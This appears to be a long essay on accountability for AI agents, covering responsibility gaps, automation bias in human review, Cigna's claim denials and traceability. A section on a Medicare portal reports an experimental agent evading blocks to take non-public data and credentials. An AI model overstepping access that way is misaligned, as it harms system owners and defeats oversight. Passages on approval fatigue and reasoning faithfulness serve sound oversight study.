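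Today's agents only partly fit his description. The language model at a returns desk usually doesn't learn from its cases, because its parameters stay fixed until the supplier replaces it. But nobody can predict its answer to every message a customer might write, so the second premise still largely applies.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard disputes the first premise. He argues that people hold each other responsible in several ways, and that some of these remain when a machine acts unpredictably. Suppose the head of product safety joined the retailer last week. Customers can fairly expect her to explain the refusals, put them right and change the rule, although she had no part in them. His argument helps an organisation that wants to know who must answer, but it helps less with blame, which is a large part of what worried Matthias, because blaming someone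 still seems to require that they could have known and done better.

The second premise has drawn a different reply, about what a person needs to control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich discusses a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. The usual argument assumes that the commander has no control over whether the weapon does unjustified harm. Himmelreich rejects this because he thinks people in command can be responsible for an outcome without steering each step towards it. The retailer's workflow manager likewise decides whether the agent may refuse anyone at all, without choosing the words of each refusal.

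Foresight works similarly. Anyone at the retailer could have known that the policy didn't cover everything and that the agent would answer anyway, even though nobody there could have known that this heater would be recalled. On this view, someone is responsible for deploying a system with known gaps. Philosophers often use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

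The reply has limits. A drunk driver knows what kind of harm to expect, while a manager may know only that something might go wrong. That is true of every product and every new employee, so knowing it can't be enough to make the manager blameworthy for whatever follows. The amount of blame also has to match the earlier choice. A manager who skipped an obvious check deserves more blame than one who tested the agent for months, even if both agents refuse the same customer.

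Another weakness of the conclusion is that an organisation may have both control and foresight even if no single person in it does. An engineer may know that the agent handles strange claims badly, while the workflow manager can take away its permission to refuse. Between them they have what Matthias requires. If they never spoke, that was a fairly ordinary failure of organisation, and a named system owner at least gives the engineer someone to warn. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson similarly argues that whether anyone answers for such machines depends on the arrangements people choose to make rather than on how complicated the machines are.

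A company could test its agent well, limit it sensibly, watch it closely and still see it do something bizarre and harmful. Perhaps nobody is to blame in that case. Peter Königs asks in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) why that should be a problem at all, and people do accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. John Danaher had warned in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that people who have suffered harm want someone to punish, and if no suitable person exists, they may choose an unsuitable one.

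So the argument does better against blame than against accountability. Whatever the agent does, the retailer can still appoint somebody to explain it, repair it and stop it from happening again. (Legal liability is a separate matter, although in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer.)

### Blame for the nearest human

When the wrong person answers for an outcome, it is often whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

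One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots, who did make serious mistakes. But the automation had also taken over most of the flying that would have kept them in practice, then returned control with confusing readings and very little time to respond.

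A company could easily build the same thing at a returns desk. Suppose the agent recommends refusing the heater claim, a reviewer with a long queue clicks "approve", and the heater starts a fire. The reviewer is the only person named in the record, but saw nothing about a recall and couldn't change the policy. People also tend to accept automated proposals too readily. When a company assigns approval to someone who fails the three tests, it mainly determines who will take the blame.

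*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a stricter standard than having a person press a button. They had autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind, and set two conditions.

Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. The heater refusal fails this condition because the reason for the 30-day limit has nothing to do with dangerous products, and the agent's decision would have been the same without the recall. A reviewer who clicked to approve the refusal wouldn't fix this, since the reviewer didn't respond to the recall either.

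The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This is different from traceability, which concerns records. Suppose the workflow manager has seen the agent improvise when the policy doesn't cover a case, and has accepted in writing that she answers for its refusals. She meets the condition, but the reviewer with the long queue doesn't.

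The conditions are hard to apply exactly. Both can be met to different degrees, and they refer to "the relevant reasons" as if the people in charge agreed on them, but finance and product safety may not. An agent that followed finance's reasons perfectly might keep refusing heaters. The retailer's rule owner has to decide which reasons count before the conditions can be used.

### One name or many

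When an agent wrongly refuses a customer, many people have contributed to the mistake. One person wrote the returns policy, another chose the agent, a buyer overlooked the recall notice, and an engineer at the supplier trained the model. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

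The argument for a single owner is mainly practical. If 11 people share a decision, a customer's complaint can be passed to all 11, and each can truthfully say the main fault lay elsewhere. A single named owner has to reply, and also has a reason to look for problems beforehand, because they know they will have to answer for the outcome.

However, naming one person may misrepresent what happened. The owner of a complicated system can't know everything that goes into it, and the other ten may take less care once they know that somebody else will answer for the outcome. When things go wrong, the company can dismiss the owner and leave the system as it was, which recreates the moral crumple zone higher up the organisation. An owner who expects that treatment will also be slow to report problems.

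Thompson wanted to judge officials personally, by what they caused, knew and chose. He rejected the two usual solutions because blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person did, and blaming the whole organisation lets every individual off. His approach suits reviews after a failure, when there is time to investigate, but it doesn't help whoever has to decide the heater claim when it arrives.

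The retailer can name a single owner in advance for each case, rule and system. That person must make the decisions, explain them and put right what goes wrong. If the heater hurts somebody, the inquiry looks at everyone who contributed, and any blame depends on what each of them knew and could have changed. The owner has to give an account, but may turn out to be the least at fault. This only works if senior managers keep to it when the press starts asking questions, and many probably wouldn't.

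### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took files that were not public. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it was training and evaluating an experimental model, which it didn't intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. OpenAI also said that one of the model's tasks was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

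Emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament show what followed. The times are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). They are in Australian time, which is why some other accounts date the breach to 18 June.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal, run by Services Australia |
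| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, following a review of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the vulnerability is real |
| Nine days after the email | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the incident |

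The damage seems to have been small. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregated data and no individual medical histories, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But the duties to stop the agent and to tell the people affected were both handled badly.

Services Australia and OpenAI could each have stopped the breach. Services Australia was responsible for the security of its own portal, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its systems had missed the breach. That failure doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own duty, because OpenAI had set the task, decided which safeguards to leave off and could end the run. Albanese said the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way round them. Each block was a sign that the agent had gone beyond the published statistics, and a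 person or a monitor at OpenAI could have acted on it.

OpenAI did not know about the breach in June and found it only later, by going back through old runs. Matthias's second premise seems to describe this well, since nobody told the agent to break in and perhaps nobody predicted that it would. OpenAI could add that the review was prompted by its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which came only in July. But the company had itself decided how closely to watch a model with reduced safeguards and access to the internet, and it could evidently have watched more closely. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet. The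 duty to stop therefore belonged to OpenAI, and although its lack of information helps explain the failure, it is a weaker excuse for it.

The duty to disclose is simpler because it doesn't depend on foresight. OpenAI had the incident on file by 12 August and wrote to the agency 29 days later. No law set a deadline, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. According to the summary in the blog Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI's reason for waiting was that it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

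OpenAI's account was still inaccurate after the wait. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. Less than three weeks later, according to IT-Online, the company said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. An early notice marked as preliminary would have been no less accurate, and Services Australia could have started securing the portal in August.

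The message also went to the wrong place. It described a "security vulnerability" and arrived where the public reports vulnerabilities, so the agency's staff first checked whether the weakness existed. Like the heater claim in the refund queue, it was an unusual case that looked like a familiar one. Services Australia had someone to read the inbox, but the news took nine days to reach the people who could deal with OpenAI on the government's behalf.

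OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the access and for the company's response, and Kwon repeated the apology to parliament on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports. Kwon gave the company's account, but that doesn't identify who inside the company could have ended the run in June or sent the email in August. In a large company, the security team may have the facts while lawyers or executives have the authority to release them. Unless one person owns disclosure, each group can wait for the other. Kwon also said that the new monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, so a faster notice was achievable.

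So far, the consequences have mostly been plans. In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a proposed regulator that could fine companies for failing to report incidents rapidly, and a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it was responsible for developing did harm that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Much as in the philosophers' reply about known gaps, the company would be at fault for the missing precautions, whether or not anyone foresaw the particular act. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government expects to bring its AI standards to parliament in 2027. The federal police said they had received no formal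 report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

The retailer's chart for the heater has a similar gap. It shows who decides a claim, who sets the policy and who stops the agent, but not who tells the other 899 buyers, or who tells the safety regulator if the agent has already turned some of them away. The head of product safety could own those notifications as well. She would need a deadline that doesn't depend on finishing the investigation, and a named contact at the regulator so that the notice doesn't go to a general inbox.

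## Making human review a real decision

A decision owner can have all the right powers and still approve whatever the agent proposes. Suppose the hypothetical returns agent attaches a recommendation to each of the 600 cases it escalates every month, and 95% of the recommendations are right. A reviewer who approved all 600 without reading them would be right 95% of the time, and 30 customers a month would get a wrong answer that a person had approved.

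### How approval becomes a habit

With 20 working days in a month, this reviewer gets 30 cases a day, and the agent's recommendation is wrong in only one or two of them. After a few weeks of agreeing with the agent, the reviewer has to make a real effort to read the next case as though the agent might be mistaken.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described a similar difficulty in industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of other tasks. One is watching for rare faults, but even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Another is taking over when something goes wrong, which requires skills that fade without use. She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors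 who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience.

The half-hour limit comes from studies of visual attention, so it may not apply to someone who decides a case every 12 minutes. Loss of skill is probably still a risk, because the agent handles the easy returns and leaves the reviewer the hard ones. A reviewer who joined after the agent was introduced may never have decided an ordinary return.

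Time targets make this worse when agreeing is quicker than disagreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Some employers have gone further and penalised staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents show that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length an algorithm projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth is defending a lawsuit over the algorithm.

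The clearest measurements of approval in a deployed agent come from programming. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

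Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command would not have harmed their work. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check. Developers protecting their own files may well do better, but it seems unlikely that they catch nearly everything.

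### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated proposal with less scrutiny than it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

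| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice. But incorrect AI recommendations can also push accuracy below its baseline, and did so significantly in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises.

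Other experiments find much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone. A returns reviewer could likewise do harm by overruling the agent when it is right.

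Incentives may explain some of these differences. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the answers. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their own work. Training also seems to help. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher of two training levels, though the sample was small.

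This is fairly encouraging for a returns desk, where reviewers know the work. But the radiologists in the mammogram experiment knew theirs too, and a speed target gives reviewers much the same incentive to work quickly as Mechanical Turk workers have.

Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real consultations, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This counts against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

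### 1.2 seconds per claim

In the fall of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill. In a letter signed by one of its medical directors, Cigna called the test not "medically necessary". ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported his case in March 2023 in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*.

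Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company would pay. When a claim didn't match the list, it went to a medical director to sign off on the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

Company documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 12 minutes each, the same claims would have taken 60,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. The medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared these cases.

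Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. PxDx lowered the cost of denying them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

Van Terheyden did appeal, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

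Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) said PxDx had helped speed up payments to physicians. Elsewhere, it described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and doesn't use algorithms or AI. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* says that, according to the company, physicians receive no more than 50 claims at a time and PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its total claims. The company also said most members pay nothing extra after such a denial.

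Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) let part of the case continue. The judge, Dale Drozd, dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and removed three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna had provided evidence that PxDx hadn't denied their claims. He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and under California's unfair competition law. Under the plaintiffs' health plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Drozd rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks only whether the allegations would make a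 valid claim if true, so the ruling doesn't establish how the doctors worked.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said the directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even on that account, a director would not have seen what the independent reviewer found in van Terheyden's medical record.

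The case is still open. In August, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) left two named plaintiffs. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the two plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna's opposition be due on 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

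### Designing the reviewer's task

A returns reviewer could see the customer's message, the order and any safety notice before seeing the agent's recommendation. A reviewer who already knows about a recall is less likely to accept "outside the 30-day window" as sufficient reason to refuse the return.

A stronger version makes reviewers record their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Compared with showing only the advice and an explanation, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice but didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

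*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) shows how much bias can remain. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct judgment in 38. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%, but the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the experts must therefore have followed it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

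Reviewers also need more choices than "approve" and "reject". Besides the "no rule" mark suggested earlier, a reviewer in the heater case needs "I need another fact" and "stop the agent from refusing this product". Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents. The gap suggests that people object when they see enough of the work to judge it, though plans may also be wrong more often.

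Disagreeing should take reviewers no more effort than agreeing. Requiring them to explain every rejection, but not every approval, makes disagreement slower. If the retailer requires reasons, it should require them for both. The reasons may still become a formality, since Bainbridge noted that people who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It might be better to require a fact that the reviewer has to look up, such as whether the product is on the regulator's recall list.

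Grouping similar cases can help, as it would with the heater claims, but it can also hurt, as when Cigna grouped claims to get them signed faster. The cases in a group should therefore share an open question, and the reviewer should be able to remove any case from the group.

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is a reason to limit how many approvals one person gives in a sitting, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The retailer could break up the day by having reviewers decide a few ordinary returns without a recommendation. Bainbridge similarly suggested giving plant operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift to keep their skills from fading.

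Reviewers who stop the process need protection from their managers' speed metrics. A reviewer who spends an hour on the first heater claim and then blocks refusals for that heater model may have the worst speed score of the month. The retailer can exclude such cases from speed targets and let reviewers pause refusals for a product without asking their manager first. There is less experimental evidence for these protections than for asking people to answer first, but the naviHealth target and Cigna's scorecards are examples of what to avoid.

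### When explanations make things worse

Having the agent explain each recommendation may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission test questions. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

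Explanations may be useful for other purposes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested them in parole decisions and found that they improved fairness. In the heater case, though, the agent could truthfully explain that the request breaks both limits, and a reviewer who checked would agree. A list of what the agent didn't check, such as product recalls, would probably be more useful.

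### A test with 20 planted errors

The retailer can measure its review by writing 20 proposals that it knows are wrong and mixing them into the queue. The payment software has to recognise them, so that approving one doesn't pay anybody. Suppose the reviewer catches 8 of the 20. The catch rate is 40%, but the sample is small. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a proportion:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

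With *p* = 0.4, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, the result is 0.416 ± 0.197, or about 22% to 61%.

The test is good evidence that this reviewer misses many errors like the planted ones. It can't distinguish a reviewer who catches a quarter of them from one who catches more than half, so the retailer shouldn't use it to rank its staff. If the reviewer caught 13 of 20 after a change to the screen, the improvement could still be luck. With 100 planted errors and 40 caught, the interval would narrow to about 31% to 50%. In Anthropic's experiment, each of 1,053 testers got one planted error. That gives an interval of about 12% to 16% for the group, but one result per person is almost no evidence about any individual tester.

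A catch rate also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 planted errors, so the retailer needs to measure how often the reviewer overturns correct proposals too. The planted errors are also limited to mistakes that someone at the retailer already knew about. Before the recall, nobody would have thought to plant a refused heater claim.

The test may also change the reviewing it is meant to measure. Adding 20 wrong proposals to a queue of 600 that already contains 30 wrong ones raises the error rate from 5% to 8%, and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing the rate of computer failure to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The retailer can reduce this loss of trust by telling reviewers that some proposals are tests and showing them afterwards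 which ones.

A 40% catch rate would also change which cases are worth reviewing. The earlier 95% confidence threshold was calculated for a $6 review, a $120 error and a reviewer who was always right. If the reviewer catches only 40% of wrong proposals and never overturns a correct one, a review saves an expected 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × $120, where *p* is now the agent's chance of being right. This exceeds $6 only when *p* is below 87.5%, so the retailer would lose money by sending this reviewer cases the agent is 90% likely to get right.

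### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can point to the person checking the results to justify adopting an algorithm it couldn't otherwise defend, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm.

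Most of the discouraging evidence concerns people who check mostly correct advice, but review may still work when experts see a few well-chosen cases. The technicians at the manufacturer Strong and Miller studied saw only the orders that the configuration system couldn't finish, so they had to solve a problem rather than approve a proposal.

The reply is reasonable, but "few" must mean few per reviewer. By Cigna's account, PxDx denials were less than 1% of its claims, but they still numbered more than 300,000 in two months. Choosing cases well is also hard when nobody anticipated them, because the reviewer never sees a heater claim that the agent has already refused.

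Green's demand for evidence applies to selective review too, and planting errors for the reviewer to find is an easy way to start gathering that evidence. A retailer whose reviewer caught 8 of 20 planted errors shouldn't raise the agent's refund limit on the grounds that a person checks the difficult cases.

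## Explainability and traceability as separate requirements

Suppose a reviewer at the invented retailer approves the agent's refusal of the heater claim. The customer complains and asks why she can't have her money back. The retailer's managers want to know who or what refused her, under which rule, and with whose permission. A company may be able to answer the customer's question but not the managers' questions, or the reverse.

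Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable and true account of why a system produced an output. A printout of the model's parameters doesn't qualify because nobody could understand it, and neither does a clear reason for a refusal if that reason played no part in it. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records what people and software did, on what inputs, under which rule and on whose authority. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar definition from legal and policy work, which treats traceability as one of the main ways to put accountability into practice.

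### Neighbouring terms

Transparency, interpretability and auditability often appear in the same lists of principles. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) compared how official bodies and researchers use such words and found that documents often use different names for the same idea. They define transparency as the ready availability of relevant information about a system, and treat traceability as one part of it. They define interpretability as the ability to understand that information, including how a model's logic turns inputs into results.

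*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) also uses transparency as the umbrella term. It separates interpretability, which developers need in order to see inside a model, from explainability, which gives users a reason. It treats auditability as support for verification and accountability.

| Property | Question about the heater refusal | Who mostly asks | What counts as a failure |
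|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Does the retailer use an agent, and for what? | Customers, regulators | The retailer hides the agent's role |
| Interpretability | What inside the model led to the refusal? | Developers, researchers | Nobody can relate the model's workings to its output |
| Explainability | Why did the retailer refuse this claim? | The customer, whoever hears her appeal | The reason is missing, unintelligible or untrue |
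| Traceability | Who or what refused it, on what inputs, under which rule and on whose authority? | Investigators, decision owners | Nobody can reconstruct a step, a rule or an approval |
| Auditability | Can an outsider check what the retailer claims about its refusals? | Auditors, regulators | The outsider has to take the retailer's word |

A system can have one of these properties without another. If ordinary software refuses every claim after day 30, the retailer can explain the refusal without interpreting any model. If the retailer keeps perfect records but won't show them to anyone, its refusals are traceable, but no outsider can audit them.

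Some frameworks merge explainability and traceability, which the table separates. The definition of traceability in *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) requires documentation that people can easily understand, which is part of explainability. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treats traceability and comprehensibility as one dimension, on the grounds that both depend on knowing what the system does and being able to explain it. Combining them is reasonable for a small team in which one engineer answers every question. But a retailer proves authority by producing an approval and tests a reason by checking whether the refusal depended on it, so a single score for both could hide a complete failure in one.

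### Kroll's wider version of traceability

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll presents traceability as a principle for putting accountability into practice. He calls for records that go beyond the history of one decision and connect what a system did mechanically with how and why people built it, so that others can understand why it behaves as it does. Kroll derived software requirements from the demands for traceability in AI principles and policy documents around the world, then compared those requirements with the available tools and found gaps.

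The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, described by Kroll (2020) in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, shows why the history of a design matters. A software routine crashed in both the active copy and the backup when it tried to fit a number into a format that was too small. The guidance software then acted on bad data, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself, with direct losses of about $370 million. The inquiry also found that the routine had no use after liftoff. Engineers had left it running in case of a short launch delay, without fully analysing what could follow, and a log of the flight alone wouldn't have revealed that decision.

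For the heater, the equivalent is a note of why somebody chose 30 days. If that person wrote that the limit was for customers who change their minds, the head of product safety can see at once that it wasn't meant for recalls. Kroll's version of traceability therefore provides part of an explanation by showing why the rule exists, but it doesn't show whether the agent refused this claim because of the rule.

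### Four versions of the heater refusal

In each of these invented versions, the customer gets the same answer on day 45.

| Version | What the retailer can reconstruct | What it can tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable and explainable | The agent refused under version 12 of the policy, using a permission that the workflow manager had approved | The claim came 15 days after the 30-day limit, and nobody considered the recall |
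| Traceable only | Every step, including the agent's reading of the policy, her message, her past returns and a fraud score | The agent considered her whole file and refused |
| Explainable only | The purchase date and the policy | The claim came 15 days after the 30-day limit |
| Neither | A note that the claim is closed | The claim doesn't meet the retailer's criteria |

In the traceable and explainable version, the retailer has still made a bad decision, but the customer can dispute the stated reason and the managers know whose permission the agent used.

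When the refusal is only traceable, the log may be complete and she still has nothing to dispute. She might send proof of the delivery date when the fraud score was what counted against her. The staff can't advise her, because the log shows what the agent read without showing which part of it mattered. (A retailer that knew the reason and kept it to itself would leave her just as stuck, though that is easier to fix.)

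The refusal that is explainable but not traceable looks better from outside, because the customer can check the reason against her receipt and the policy. But if the letter is signed "The Returns Team", she can't tell from it who authorised the refusal. The agent may have refused the claim alone, a reviewer may have approved the refusal, or someone may have used the agent's account, and the stated reason could be the same in each case. The retailer doesn't know whose permission to withdraw, either.

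In the last version, an embarrassed manager will probably ask the agent why it refused. The agent will write a reason, and the case will then look like the version that was explainable but not traceable.

### Asking the agent why

When the manager asks about the refusal, the model generates new text from its instructions and the case information available to it, rather than retrieving a record of the calculation that produced the refusal. Because the policy is part of its input, the model is likely to cite the 30-day limit whether or not the limit determined the outcome. The supplier may also have replaced the model since then, in which case the explanation comes from a different system than the one that made the decision.

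Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, notes that auditing standards rank inquiry (asking people) as weak evidence that auditors should combine with inspection or reperformance. An agent's account of its actions deserves no more trust than a clerk's, but the retailer can compare it with the record of tool calls. If the account includes checking the delivery date, the record should contain a query to the order system.

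The retailer can reperform the decision by rerunning the claim with one fact changed. Suppose it changes the purchase date so that the claim arrives on day 20, then runs the case 20 times. Because the claim is for $340, the agent should now pass it to a person. If the agent still refuses the claim in 17 of the runs, the 30-day limit wasn't the real obstacle, and the retailer could next try removing a note that this customer returns a lot of goods.

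Such a test needs a better record than tracing does. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) defines levels of record-keeping for high-risk agents. At one level, an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of steps behind a decision. At the next, the investigator can rerun a chosen step with a different action while holding the randomness in the rest of the run fixed. According to the paper, most monitoring software already provides the lower level, but only the higher one lets an investigator determine which component caused the outcome.

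### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a company might save that text as the explanation. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects the factors that produced the output. Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint, such as a remark that favours one answer. In cases where the hint changed the answer, they check whether it appears in the written reasoning.

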